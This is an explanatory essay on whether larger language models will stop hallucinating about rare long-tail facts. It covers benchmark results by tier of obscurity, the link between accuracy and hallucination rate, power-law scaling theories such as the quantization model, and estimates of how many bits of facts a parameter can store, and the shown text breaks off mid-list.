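# Will larger language models stop hallucinating about rare facts?

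## What are long-tail facts, and when is a model confidently wrong about them?

A large language model is a computer program that answers a question by continuing the text it is given. Its answers are mostly right on well-known subjects but often wrong on obscure ones. A wrong answer usually reads just like a right one, with the same fluent tone and equally exact dates. People call such errors hallucinations. Developers keep building larger models and training them on more text, which raises the question of whether this alone will eliminate these errors.

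A great many web pages name Oslo as the capital of Norway. Far fewer give 1932 as the year the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened, and very few give 1810 as the year the town of Eliot, Maine, was founded.

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested 201 models on about 1,300 short questions in seven tiers of obscurity. The table shows three of them: Gemma 3 27B, a small open model from Google, and two leading models of the first half of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Each cell gives the percentage of a tier's questions that the model answered correctly and the percentage it answered incorrectly. Most of the remainder are refusals.

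| Tier, with an example question | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-5.5 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: capital of Norway | 98 / 1 | 100 / 0 | 99 / 1 |
| 3: year of the Battle of Hastings | 64 / 36 | 99 / 1 | 99 / 1 |
| 5: founding year of Eliot, Maine | 15 / 85 | 95 / 4 | 91 / 5 |
| 6: founding year of the Museu da Misericórdia | 6 / 93 | 67 / 31 | 60 / 15 |
| 7: country of Tadekho Hill | 8 / 91 | 20 / 72 | 20 / 20 |

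Gemma goes from nearly always right, to sometimes right, to nearly always wrong. The two larger models decline in the same way, but several tiers later. In the middle stretch, a model may also give different answers to the same question on different tries, so Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, asked every question eight times and gave credit only when more than half of the gradable answers were correct.

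How often a model answers wrongly depends on the kind of question as well as its obscurity. Li found wrong answers on 37–47% of questions about years and on fewer than 1% of those about capitals. Much of that gap must come from capitals being better known, but years are also easy to get wrong because any plausible four-digit number looks like an answer.

### Where a model's facts come from

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers (often hundreds of billions of them) that training adjusts. The model processes and generates text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pretraining, developers tune the parameters so that the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and the model learns most of its facts at this stage. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant using example conversations and human feedback. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026)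 observe in their survey, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, that feedback can push a model to hedge or decline to answer obscure questions. A model's parametric knowledge is whatever it can answer from its weights alone, without search or documents.

A fact here means a specific association that can't be worked out from other knowledge. The year ten years before 1932 doesn't count, because anyone who can subtract can find it. Li writes each fact as an entity, an attribute and a value (Eliot, founding year, 1810) and removed questions that a rule could answer. Guessing still helps a little, since a founding year probably falls between 1500 and 2025. But choosing among those roughly 500 candidates takes about 9 bits of information, which the model must already have. Calderon and colleagues start from a looser unit, a proposition that links two entities in a Wikipedia passage,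 but they discard any that a reader could guess or that could change over time, so they end up with much the same kind of fact.

A fact's exposure count is the number of times the training text states it, including repeats. The idea owes much to *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022), which matched questions to relevant pretraining documents. Accuracy rose with the number of relevant documents, and the paper's evidence indicated that the documents caused the rise.

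A fact's exposure count can be low even when its subject is famous. *RPDR* (2026), a paper on answering rare questions, counts a question as long-tail when its subject appears less often than some threshold. This measure is convenient, but it misses facts like the opening year of a famous bridge, because every text about the bridge repeats its name and only a few give the year. In Li's results, for subjects with articles in at least 16 language editions of Wikipedia, the models got 73% of name questions right but only 47% of year questions. For subjects with five editions or fewer, the figures were 30% and 26%. (The famous group had just 39 questions, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.) Founding years of towns were harder than the towns' prominence would predict, probably because the date tends to appear in a single "History" section, while other pages about the town cover other topics.

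Nobody outside the leading companies can count how often a fact appears in their training data, so researchers use stand-ins, such as visits to a Wikipedia page or the number of scholarly works on a topic. A stand-in that measures the subject rather than the specific fact also has the bridge problem.

### The long tail

When facts are ranked from most to least often stated, their frequencies roughly follow a power law, also known as Zipf's law, in which the k-th fact has a frequency proportional to k^-(1+α). A smaller tail exponent α makes the curve fall less steeply and leaves more of the total frequency in the tail. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) ranked about 65,000 scholarly concepts and found a slope that corresponds to an α of about 0.24. This figure is only a guide, because the study ranked concepts rather than facts and the slope varied considerably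 between broad fields and niche topics. The table below applies this α, and a larger one for comparison, to a hypothetical training set in which the most common fact appears a billion times.

| Rank of the fact | Times stated, α = 0.24 | Times stated, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 190,000 | 32,000 |
| 100,000 | 630 | 32 |
| 1,000,000 | 36 | 1 |
| 10,000,000 | 2 | less than 1 |

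With α at 0.24, nine million of the first ten million facts appear 36 times or fewer. These facts make up the long tail, the very many facts that are each stated only a few times. No sharp bend in the curve marks where the tail begins, and Badhe and colleagues report that the literature has no agreed definition. Some researchers include whole languages and cultures with little text online. The shape of the curve also matters for forecasting, because one derivation of scaling laws (the regular gains that models make as they grow) starts from it.

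### The frontier and the confidently wrong region

A model's frontier is the level of rarity at which it answers half of the questions correctly. Smith and colleagues asked models for scholarly references on 24 topics and found that recall quality follows an S-shaped curve in model size and topic frequency. Half is a sensible threshold because such a curve is steepest at its midpoint, where a small increase in rarity lowers recall the most. In the results above, Gemma's frontier lies between the Hastings and Eliot tiers, while the frontiers of GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 both lie between the museum and the hill.

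The confidently wrong region consists of the questions that a model answers falsely without signalling doubt. Most of these questions lie beyond the frontier, but not every question beyond the frontier has to be one of them. On the hardest tier, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 each answered 20% of the questions correctly, but GPT-5.5 answered 72% wrongly and Claude Fable 5 only 20%. The two models know about equally little at this tier, but Claude Fable 5 abstained more often, meaning that it declined to answer or said "I don't know".

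A simple identity separates the two quantities. It follows from the definitions that Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, adopted for a test of 6,000 expert-level questions. They sort answers into four grades. Asked for the heating value of a certain fuel, which is 24.8, a model that replies "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that it cannot be certain counts as not attempted. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. The hallucination rate is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of questions that the model did not get right. Multiplying the hallucination rate by the share not answered correctly gives incorrect answers as a share of all questions:

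wrong-answer share = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate

Suppose a model is asked 1,000 questions, gets 600 right and 300 wrong, and declines 100. Its accuracy is 60%. Its hallucination rate, the share of the remaining 400 questions that it gets wrong instead of declining, is 300/400, or 75%. Its wrong-answer share is 0.4 × 0.75, or 30%. Its developer can halve that share in two ways. The model could learn enough to get 800 right while its hallucination rate stays at 75%, or it could learn nothing and decline 250 questions instead of 100. Either way, it gets 150 wrong. Users who look only at the errors will see the same improvement, although the first model answers 200 more questions correctly.

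Real models differ in both accuracy and hallucination rate. When Jackson and colleagues published their results in November 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 shared the highest accuracy, 39%, with hallucination rates of 64% and 81%. By the identity, they were wrong on about 39% and 49% of all questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a much smaller model, had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%, so it was wrong on 22% of all questions. Among models of known size, accuracy rose with the number of parameters, but the hallucination rate did not consistently fall. All of these models were told that admitting ignorance was better than giving a wrong answer, so they may perform worse in ordinary use.

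Declining to answer can reduce a model's errors, but declining too often makes it less useful. *KGHaluBench* (2026), which tests models' knowledge of a range of entities, found that Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B showed equal knowledge, with 38.8% of their answers matching the reference descriptions. Llama declined far more often and was wrong on 30% of the questions, compared with 59% for Gemma. But Claude Sonnet 4 declined 49% of the questions in that test and a small OpenAI model declined 56%, and an assistant that declined that often would be of limited use.

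Published hallucination rates may not be comparable, because authors use the term for different fractions. The 30% and 59% in *KGHaluBench* are shares of all questions, although the paper calls them hallucination rates. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) also divides wrong answers by all questions, and Li uses the term in both senses. The invented model above could thus have a "hallucination rate" of 75% or 30% for the same behaviour.

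### Three ways to weight facts

How much of the tail a model has covered depends on how we count. Consider, for example, a model that has learned only the million most common facts in the earlier invented world, with α at 0.24 and a limit of ten million facts.

The model has covered 10% of the facts if each counts equally, but almost 99% if each is weighted by how often text states it, because the most common facts account for nearly all the statements. Pretraining applies a similar weighting to the second, since the expected training signal from a fact is proportional to its frequency, as Badhe and colleagues explain. A model can therefore do very well on the measure that drives its training and still lack nine out of ten facts.

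Users care about a third weighting, which is how often people ask about each fact. People seldom ask about what they already know, so their questions are probably about rare facts more often than text is. Suppose, for illustration, that they ask about the k-th fact in proportion to 1/k.

| Weighting | Covered by the commonest million facts | Gain from learning a million more |
|---|---|---|
| Each fact equally | 10% | 10 points |
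| By how often text states it | 98.6% | 0.5 points |
| By how often people ask | 86% | 4 points |

How close the model is to knowing enough depends on how the facts are weighted, which differs in each row. If facts are weighted by how often they appear in the text, the model has learned nearly all of them. If each fact counts equally, it has learned very few and may never learn them all, because new obscure facts keep appearing, such as those about small museums. If facts are weighted by how often people ask about them, the model still lacks the answer to about one question in seven. That gap is large enough to matter, but perhaps small enough to fix.

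None of the benchmarks above draws its questions in proportion to what people ask. Li gives each tier of obscurity the same weight, and Jackson and colleagues deliberately kept questions that were hard for leading models. The share of wrong answers on these benchmarks is therefore a poor estimate of how often a user will get a false answer, though it is useful for comparing models.

### What would count as a yes

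The question is how fast larger models and more training data shrink the confidently wrong region, and whether that is fast enough to matter. To be fast enough, rising accuracy would have to reduce the share of wrong answers on rare facts until errors on the questions people ask are about as rare as errors on capital cities already are, at under 1%. This would have to happen within years, not decades. If models improved only by abstaining more often, they would be safer to use but would know no more than before. Much the same is true of retrieval, in which a system fetches documents when it is asked a question.

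On the hardest tier, GPT-5.5 had a hallucination rate of about 90%. By the identity, it would need an accuracy of nearly 99% at that rate to bring its share of wrong answers down to 1%. Claude Fable 5, with a rate of about 25%, would need an accuracy of 96%. Both models had an accuracy of 20%. In 2022 Kandpal and colleagues estimated that the models of the day would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to become competitive on questions with little support in the training text.

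## If facts follow a power law, how fast should scale reach the rare ones?

How much a model would have to grow to close that gap depends on how quickly it learns rarer facts as it grows. Several papers derive scaling laws from the frequencies of the things a model has to learn, and the same derivations give the rate at which a growing model learns the rarer ones.

### The quantization model

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes an explanation for why a model's average performance improves smoothly as the model grows, while particular abilities often appear suddenly. It suggests that knowledge and skill come in indivisible pieces, called quanta, each of which a model has either learned or not. A quantum may retrieve a fact, carry out an algorithm or supply some other basic skill. Learning each one produces a small jump in performance, and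 many such jumps averaged together look like a smooth curve.

The proposal consists of three hypotheses. The first is that predicting text breaks down into a list of quanta, and a model's performance depends only on which of them it has learned. The second is that some quanta are useful more often than others and models learn them in order of usefulness, so a larger model has learned more of the list. The third is that the frequency with which predictions use the k-th quantum follows a power law, p_k ∝ k^-(1+α).

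A scaling law follows in a few steps. Loss is the standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, and it is high when the model gave little probability to the token that actually came next. Suppose that each prediction depends on exactly one quantum. Suppose also that the average loss is b where the model lacks the quantum and a smaller number, a, where it has it. A model that has learned the first n quanta then has a mean loss of

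L_n = a × (p_1 + … + p_n) + b × (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

The frequencies add up to 1, so this equals a plus (b − a) times the second bracket. That bracket is the unlearned share of use, meaning the share of predictions that call for a quantum the model lacks. For large n an integral approximates the sum, and the integral of k^-(1+α) from n to infinity is n^-α/α. Hence

L_n − a ≈ constant × n^-α

The left-hand side is the excess loss, the part that further learning could remove. It is proportional to the unlearned share, so both fall as n^-α.

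### From quanta to parameters and data

If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, C, then a model with N parameters has room for about N/C quanta. In that case n grows in proportion to N, and the unlearned share falls as N^-α.

Data can also be the limit. Suppose that a model learns a quantum once the training set contains τ examples that use it. (For a fact, τ is the exposure count that the fact needs.) A training set of D examples contains about D × p_k examples of the k-th quantum, so the last one that the model learns is the one for which D × p_n = τ. Since p_n is proportional to n^-(1+α), solving for n gives

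n ∝ (D/τ)^(1/(1+α))

Substituting this into n^-α gives an unlearned share that falls as (D/τ)^(-α/(1+α)). The data exponent, α/(1+α), is smaller than the parameter exponent, α, because ten times the text yields less than ten times as many quanta. For models that read each text only once, Michaud and colleagues get the same exponent by assuming that the training time needed to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency.

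### What the exponent is worth

Michaud and colleagues estimated α in two ways. They got 0.083 from the loss curve of Pythia, a family of open models, and 0.24 from an attempt to measure the frequencies of quanta directly. Each row in the table below assumes that only the named resource limits the model.

| Effect on the unlearned share of use | α = 0.083 | α = 0.24 |
|---|---|---|
| Cut from ten times the parameters | 17% | 42% |
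| Growth in parameters that halves it | 4,200 times | 18 times |
| Cut from ten times the data | 16% | 36% |
| Growth in data that halves it | 8,500 times | 36 times |

Increasing a model's parameters tenfold multiplies the share of facts it hasn't learned by 10^-α, so halving that share takes 2^(1/α) times as many parameters. Because α is in the denominator of the exponent, a roughly threefold decrease in α can raise the required growth from 18-fold to 4,200-fold, more than 200 times as much. Developers could plausibly achieve an 18-fold increase. A 4,200-fold increase would turn a model of one trillion parameters into one of 4,200 trillion, and the next halving would take another factor of 4,200.

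The model can learn a great many facts in the meantime. The next table uses the same formula but assumes an infinite list of quanta, whereas the earlier invented world had ten million facts.

| Quanta learned | Unlearned share, α = 0.083 | Unlearned share, α = 0.24 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 30% | 3.2% |
| 10 million | 25% | 1.8% |
| 100 million | 21% | 1.1% |
| 1 billion | 17% | 0.6% |

Under the equal-cost assumption, each row needs a model ten times as large as the row above. At the lower α, a model a thousand times as large has a thousand times as much knowledge, but still lacks the knowledge needed for 17% of predictions. The nine million quanta added between the first row and the second account for only 5% of use, because each one is rarely needed.

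Progress looks much faster when measured by the rarest fact the model can learn. Ten times the parameters takes the model ten times further down the list, where each quantum is 10^(1+α) times rarer, or 12 times at the lower α and 17 times at the higher. Ten times the data takes it to quanta ten times rarer, whatever α is. To learn a fact 100 times rarer than the rarest it now knows, a model would need about 70 times as many parameters at the lower α and 41 times as many at the higher.

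The value of α therefore matters little for a fixed set of questions. A model that keeps growing will eventually learn facts of any given rarity, and its scores on a fixed benchmark will rise at a similar pace whether α is high or low. But α greatly affects the share of users' questions that are about facts too rare for the model to know. Rare facts probably make up a larger share of people's questions than of text, and if so, the share of questions that a model cannot answer will fall even more slowly.

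### Why the two estimates disagree

The lower figure comes from an ordinary curve of mean loss against model size. Michaud and colleagues ran Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters (not counting those that encode the vocabulary) on about ten million tokens of text and found that mean loss fell as N^-0.083, where N is the number of parameters. They fitted the curve to only the six smallest models because the largest did not lie on it.

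To get the higher figure, they tried to identify individual quanta. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, and for each one computed the gradient, the set of small changes to the parameters that would improve the prediction. Two predictions with similar gradients presumably rely on the same part of the network, so they grouped predictions by gradient and treated each group as a quantum. In one group, for example, the model was continuing a sequence of numbers. When they ranked the groups by size, the slope between ranks 100 and 1,000 was about −1.24, which corresponds to an α of 0.24.

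This method is rough. The authors put its uncertainty at 0.2 or more, and on artificial data with a known slope of −1.4 it returned about −1.1. They therefore consider the two estimates compatible. But with an uncertainty of 0.2, α could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.44, and halving the unlearned share could take anywhere from 5 times to 34 million times the scale. Because the range is so wide, the estimates' compatibility only weakly supports the theory and can't be used to make a forecast.

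A loss curve is also likely to give a lower figure than the frequencies do, for two reasons. The derivation above assumed that every missing quantum adds the same loss, but in practice a rare answer is more surprising than a common one, so missing it adds more. An appendix to the paper shows that this introduces an extra logarithmic term, which would make an α of 0.24 appear as a slope of only about 0.19 at a million quanta. The theory also concerns only excess loss, so a power law fitted to the total loss, including the part that no model can remove, will be too flat.

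Neither estimate came from measuring the frequencies of facts. The loss curve averages over everything involved in predicting text, most of it grammar and style, while the groups came from predictions that were already easy for a tiny model. Smith and colleagues' ranking of scholarly concepts, which also gave an α of about 0.24, is closer to the kind of knowledge in question. The match is probably partly luck, since the two studies counted such different things, but it makes the higher value more plausible for the frequencies of facts. How fast real models exploit those frequencies is a separate question.

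### Tests of the model

Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on a puzzle they built to satisfy its assumptions. Each input begins with 500 control bits, exactly one of which is on, selecting one of 500 subtasks. The network must then report whether three particular bits among the next 100 contain an odd number of ones. Each subtask has its own three positions, so learning one doesn't help with another. The frequencies of the subtasks followed a power law with α set to 0.4.

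Small neural networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency. Loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped quickly, while average loss fell smoothly as a power law in parameters, data and training time. The exponents matched the theory only roughly. For training time, the theory gave 0.29 and the experiment about 0.45, because rare subtasks took less extra training than their rarity implied. The data exponent was also too high when α was small, which the researchers suspect was because they stopped training before the networks had learned every subtask they could. The number of subtasks the networks eventually learned did grow approximately as D^(1/(1+α)).

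These results show that the mechanism can produce a scaling law, but it is much less clear whether it does so in language. In the puzzle, a network has either solved a subtask or not, so its losses fall into two separate groups, but Pythia's losses on tokens don't divide this way. Loss fell abruptly at one model size on a few tokens, but improved at several sizes on most.

Michaud and colleagues take this as a sign that most tokens depend on several quanta at once, and they call such tokens polygenic, after traits that depend on many genes. But enough quanta can account for any smooth curve, and the researchers concede that it may be simpler to treat learning as smooth. Some of the abrupt drops could also be noise, since there was only one training run at each model size. For training time, an α of 0.083 implies an exponent of about 0.077, which is higher than the 0.037 to 0.06 measured in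 the Pythia runs.

Polygenic tokens are less of a problem for facts than for language in general. The founding year of Eliot, Maine, is a single association that a model can't infer from anything else it has learned, so it is about as good a candidate for a quantum as any. Even so, a model that knows roughly when English settlers founded towns in Maine will do better on the first two digits.

The quantization model also implies that extra text should help larger models more, because a model that has run out of capacity cannot store what the extra text contains. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*. They trained models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on four amounts of text, from 100 million to 400 million tokens, repeating the text as many times as worked best. The extra text helped the larger models more. Under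 the widely used Chinchilla law, it should help all sizes equally, because shortages of parameters and of data add separate penalties to the loss.

A formula based on quanta fitted the 20 results with a typical error of 0.013, against 0.027 for the Chinchilla law, despite having one fewer adjustable number. A variant called SoftQ, which adds an adjustable number to set how sharply the limiting factor changes from parameters to data, reduced the error to 0.008. It also did best on another group's data. These results support the way the quantization model combines parameters and data, but they are weak evidence that knowledge comes in discrete pieces, since any theory with the same behaviour at the two extremes would lead to a similar formula.

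The SoftQ fit gives another value of α. For a model of unlimited size, excess loss falls as the amount of text to the power −0.125, which corresponds to an α of about 0.14. Halving the unlearned share would then take about 130 times the parameters. The models were tiny by current standards, and the fitted loss floor is 0.3, although even a 1.4-billion-parameter model had a loss above 3. Because the exponent depends on a floor so far below the observed losses, it is weak evidence on its own, but it shows how easily the answer changes.

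### Other routes from power laws to scaling laws

The data half of the argument predates the quantization model. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, analysed a simple learner, a lookup table that stores every item it sees and fails only on new ones. After n observations, the probability that it fails on the next one is the sum over all items of θ_i × (1 − θ_i)^n, where θ_i is the frequency of item i. Statisticians call this probability the missing mass. If the frequencies follow a power law, it declines as n^(-α/(1+α)).

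This is the same data exponent, reached with τ equal to 1. The threshold therefore affects the size of the unlearned share but not the rate of improvement. If facts need 100 exposures instead of one, the unlearned share at an α of 0.24 is about 2.4 times as large for the same amount of text.

Hutter also considered other distributions. If there are finitely many items, all equally common, errors shrink exponentially toward zero once the learner has had time to see them. If frequencies fall off exponentially, errors decline as 1/n. Improvement as slow as that of language models requires a heavy tail. Hutter calls the lookup table totally unrealistic as a model of deep learning and does not include model size in the analysis.

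*From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (Dębowski, 2025) reaches the result from linguistics. It starts with Zipf's law and derives Heaps' law, under which the number of distinct words in a text of length t grows only as t^β, where β = 1/(1+α). Under Hilberg's hypothesis, the information in a text also grows as t^β once we subtract a constant amount per word. Each further page therefore adds less that is new, which limits how fast loss can fall.

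To connect words with information, Dębowski uses an artificial source of text in which each statement gives a topic number and the result of a coin toss for that topic. The coin is tossed only once per topic, so the result is unpredictable the first time the topic comes up and certain afterwards, which makes it a fact in the strict sense.

Compression experiments on texts of up to billions of words suggest a β of about 0.8, or an α of 0.25. Excess loss should then fall with exponents of 0.2 for data and 0.25 for parameters, but Kaplan and colleagues measured 0.095 and 0.076 in 2020. For text in general, Dębowski proves only that loss can fall no faster than the predicted exponents allow, and it may well fall more slowly. The two estimates of α could therefore also differ because the statistics of text permit a value of about 0.25 but the models trained so far improve more slowly. The 18-fold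 figure would then be close to a best case.

*Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats a model as a compressed copy of its training text. The paper assumes a text with a fixed grammar and an ever-growing stock of facts whose frequencies follow a power law. A learner's error on the grammar falls quickly, roughly as 1/D, while its error on the facts falls slowly, again as D^(-α/(1+α)) in the notation used here. For a model with limited memory, the paper also recovers the parameter exponent, α.

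They then trained models on artificial data about individuals. When some individuals appeared far more often than others, loss fell as a power law in model size, and each model had a frequency below which it failed to learn the facts, however long it trained. When all individuals were equally common, the power law disappeared. As model size increased, loss stayed nearly flat up to a critical size, then dropped sharply and levelled off. Because the experimenters set the frequencies themselves, this is better evidence than Pythia's loss curve that the power law in the data causes the one in the loss, at least when the data consist of facts.

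Ordinary text may be different. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predict the data exponent from two other properties of text: how fast the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance between them, and how much easier the next token becomes to predict as the context grows. Their formula has no free parameters, and it closely matched the curves of models they trained on children's stories and Wikipedia.

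If they are right, a loss curve mostly reflects how well models use longer contexts, and we can learn little about facts from the figure of 0.083. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, a 2025 paper on how networks learn layered structure, likewise classes the accounts of Hutter and of Michaud and colleagues as theories of memorisation. That is a serious limitation in a theory of language, but it matters less here because rare facts have to be memorised anyway.

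### Which assumptions fail for facts

The sharp threshold is the easiest assumption to give up. Recall of scholarly references follows an S-shaped curve, so the boundary between what real models recall and what they miss is gradual. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, found a similar pattern in AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself. The positions it meets also follow a power law, and its errors on Connect Four positions rose smoothly with rarity. However, Neumann and Gros point out that positions are probably not independent quanta.

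A blurred frontier between learned and unlearned facts need not change the exponent. In Hutter's model, the chance that the learner has met an item rises gradually with the item's frequency, and the unlearned share still falls at the usual rate. The exponent stays the same as long as common facts are almost certain to be learned and the curve relating frequency to the chance of learning keeps its shape as the frontier moves. But a language model will miss some facts well inside a blurred frontier and know some beyond it.

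A strict order of learning is a stronger assumption, and the evidence for it is mixed. AlphaZero did best on the positions it met most often, even though those were the hardest to analyse. When Neumann and Gros changed how randomly AlphaZero chose its moves, which changed the power law of the positions, the scaling exponent changed too, but not in the linear way the quantization model implies. In the game of Oware, the largest networks got better at common endgame positions and worse at openings that smaller networks handled well. A model that forgets common things as it grows would contradict the theory, but Neumann and Gros suggest this happened because a program playing against itself learns from shifting targets, whereas pretraining text stays the same.

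For language models, the order also depends on what developers do with the text. Dropping duplicate pages or repeating an encyclopedia several times changes exposure counts, which moves facts up or down the order. This can bring chosen rare facts within reach sooner than α alone would suggest, but it doesn't help with facts that the favoured sources leave out.

Another assumption is that every fact takes the same number of parameters to store. This cannot be exactly true, since a date holds less information than a long name. But if the variation is unrelated to rarity, it changes only the average number of parameters per fact. In Pan and colleagues' calculation of the best use of a limited memory, common knowledge gets more room than rare knowledge and the rarest gets none, yet the exponent is still α.

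The exponent would be smaller if rarer facts took more parameters to store. If the number of parameters needed for the k-th most common fact grows as k^c, the total for n facts grows as n^(1+c), and the unlearned share falls as N^(-α/(1+c)). Lowering the exponent from α = 0.24 to the Pythia curve's 0.083 through this effect alone would require a c of about 1.9, so a fact ten times further down the list would take almost 80 times as many parameters. That increase seems far too steep, so differences in storage requirements are unlikely to explain most of the gap between the two estimates. Allen-Zhu and Li found that the amount of knowledge a model stores grows in proportion to its size, at least when all facts are equally common.

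## What does it cost a model to learn one fact, and can training make it cheaper?

To learn a fact, a model needs enough parameters to store it, and the fact has to appear enough times in the training text. Developers can add parameters, but the number of appearances depends on the text. The quantization model treats both requirements as constants, the parameters per quantum (C) and the examples needed to learn it (τ). Experiments give rough values for both and suggest that neither is really constant.

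### Room in the weights

The number of possible settings of a model's parameters limits how many facts it can learn. A model with W parameters of b bits each has at most 2^(bW) possible settings. If each of K subjects can have any of V values, there are V^K possible sets of facts, and a model able to learn any of these sets needs a different setting for each. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) shows that bW must therefore be at least K × log2(V). In principle, a 16-bit parameter could hold up to 16 bits of facts.

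Trained models store much less. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented up to 20 million people and gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. Because the values were random, the information in them was easy to count. A birth date was one of 67,200 possibilities, which is 16 bits, and a university was one of 300, which is 8 bits. All the facts about one person, including a pronoun, came to 47.6 bits. They trained models on sentences about these people, then calculated how many bits each model had stored from the probability it gave to the correct names and values.

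When the training text stated each fact about a person 1,000 times, GPT-2-style models with 1 million to 500 million parameters could store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. With 100 exposures, the peak was about 1 bit per parameter. The models had learned more than the wording, since after training on questions about half of the people, they could answer most questions about the other half.

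*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher figure of about 3.6 bits per parameter. The researchers trained very small models, with 80,000 to 7 million parameters, on strings of random tokens. Random strings have no patterns to learn, so a model that predicts them better than chance must have memorised them. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, which suggests that the limit comes from training rather than from the precision of the parameters.

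Part of the gap between 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter comes from what each method counts. *Linger and Lose* (2026) applied a version of the Morris estimator to artificial biographies and got 2.5 to 3.3 bits per parameter, because the estimator also counts information about a person beyond the listed attributes. In another random-data experiment, *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) got about 0.8 bits per parameter. For facts, 2 bits is the most useful of these figures, since it includes only what a question could ask for.

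In *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) trained models on real facts, such as founding dates and legal representatives, from a table of ten million companies. They defined a model's capacity as the largest number of facts it could be trained on while still reproducing at least 95% of them. Capacity grew in proportion to model size, up to their largest model of 0.5 billion parameters. They found the same pattern for Wikidata, a public database of about 15 billion facts, and estimated that memorising all of it would take about 1,000 billion parameters and 100 epochs (passes through the data).

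That works out at 67 parameters per fact. Allen-Zhu and Li measured 1 bit per parameter at 100 exposures, which would make each fact about 67 bits, a plausible size for a database full of names and identification codes. The two results roughly agree, although the Wikidata estimate extends a straight line to a model about 2,000 times larger than any in the experiment. The line may also overestimate the number of parameters needed. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) argues that both Lu and colleagues and Morris and colleagues tuned and trained their models too little to reach full capacity on the larger datasets.

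### How many facts fit in a trillion parameters?

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with one trillion parameters could hold 2 trillion bits. If a fact takes 50 bits, the model could hold 40 billion facts, more than twice as many as Wikidata contains. Fifty bits is generous, since it covers everything about one of the invented people. A founding year takes 9 bits, so the same model could hold about 220 billion of them.

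The next table applies conditions that Allen-Zhu and Li tested on small models to this hypothetical one.

| Condition | Bits per parameter | Facts of 50 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 exposures per fact | 2 | 40 billion |
| The same, with weights then rounded to 4 bits | 0.7 | 14 billion |
| 100 exposures per fact | 1 | 20 billion |
| The same, in a mixture-of-experts model | 0.7 | 13 billion |
| 100 exposures per fact, with seven-eighths of the text about other people | 0.05 | 1 billion |

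A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, which reduces the computation needed to run it. The one in this test used about 9% of its parameters per token but stored almost as many facts as an ordinary model of the same total size. Total parameter count is therefore a better guide than active parameter count to how many facts a model can store.

Rounding the weights to 8 bits removed no knowledge, but rounding them to 4 bits removed more than half of it. *Linger and Lose* found that low precision mainly damages facts about individuals, while knowledge of sentence patterns survives even when each weight can take only three values. A compressed model can therefore write as fluently as before while storing fewer facts.

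The last row shows by far the largest loss. In that experiment, one-eighth of the text described the people the model was supposed to learn. The rest was filler about people drawn from a pool of 100 million, so large that each appeared less than once on average. This filler cut the model's capacity for the useful facts 20-fold, even though the model saw each of those facts as often as before. Filler that repeatedly described the same thousand people did no harm. Web text contains plenty of both kinds, including many details that appear only once, such as product serial numbers.

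A real model also has to use its weights for grammar, reasoning, programming and much else. Lu and colleagues found that models memorised fewer facts when they also had to learn to classify product reviews or judge whether one sentence follows from another.

Models also store facts inefficiently. Learning both who represents a company and which company a person represents took about as much capacity as learning two unrelated facts. The same was true of two companies' longitudes and the difference between them, which the model could have calculated by subtraction. Some pairs of facts did take less capacity together, such as a company's type and the code for that type.

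### How a model gains and loses a fact

The figures of 100 and 1,000 exposures come from models trained from scratch on little except facts. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) tested what a single exposure does during ordinary pretraining. They inserted passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars, into the training data of an open model called OLMo. Some passages appeared once, and others appeared ten times, 100 training steps apart, either word for word or paraphrased.

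Each exposure immediately made the correct answer more probable, but the gain faded as training moved on to other text. Every doubling of the time since the last exposure removed roughly the same share of the gain. The model learns a common fact because new gains arrive before the old ones have faded, and they add up until the correct answer is the most probable one.

If the exposures are too far apart, each gain disappears before the next arrives. Chang and colleagues therefore propose a "learnability threshold", an interval beyond which a model never learns a fact, however long it trains. They estimated it by extending the fading curves to zero and didn't test facts that appear so seldom, so the threshold remains a hypothesis. If it is right, how often a fact appears per trillion tokens matters more than its total number of exposures. Adding text with the same mixture of content would then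 do little to help a model learn the rarest facts.

Several things changed how quickly the facts faded:

- Word-for-word repeats gave a larger immediate gain than paraphrases but faded faster, and the two ended up at about the same level.
- Cutting the batch (the amount of text the model processes before each update) to a sixteenth shortened the estimated threshold interval dozens of times over.
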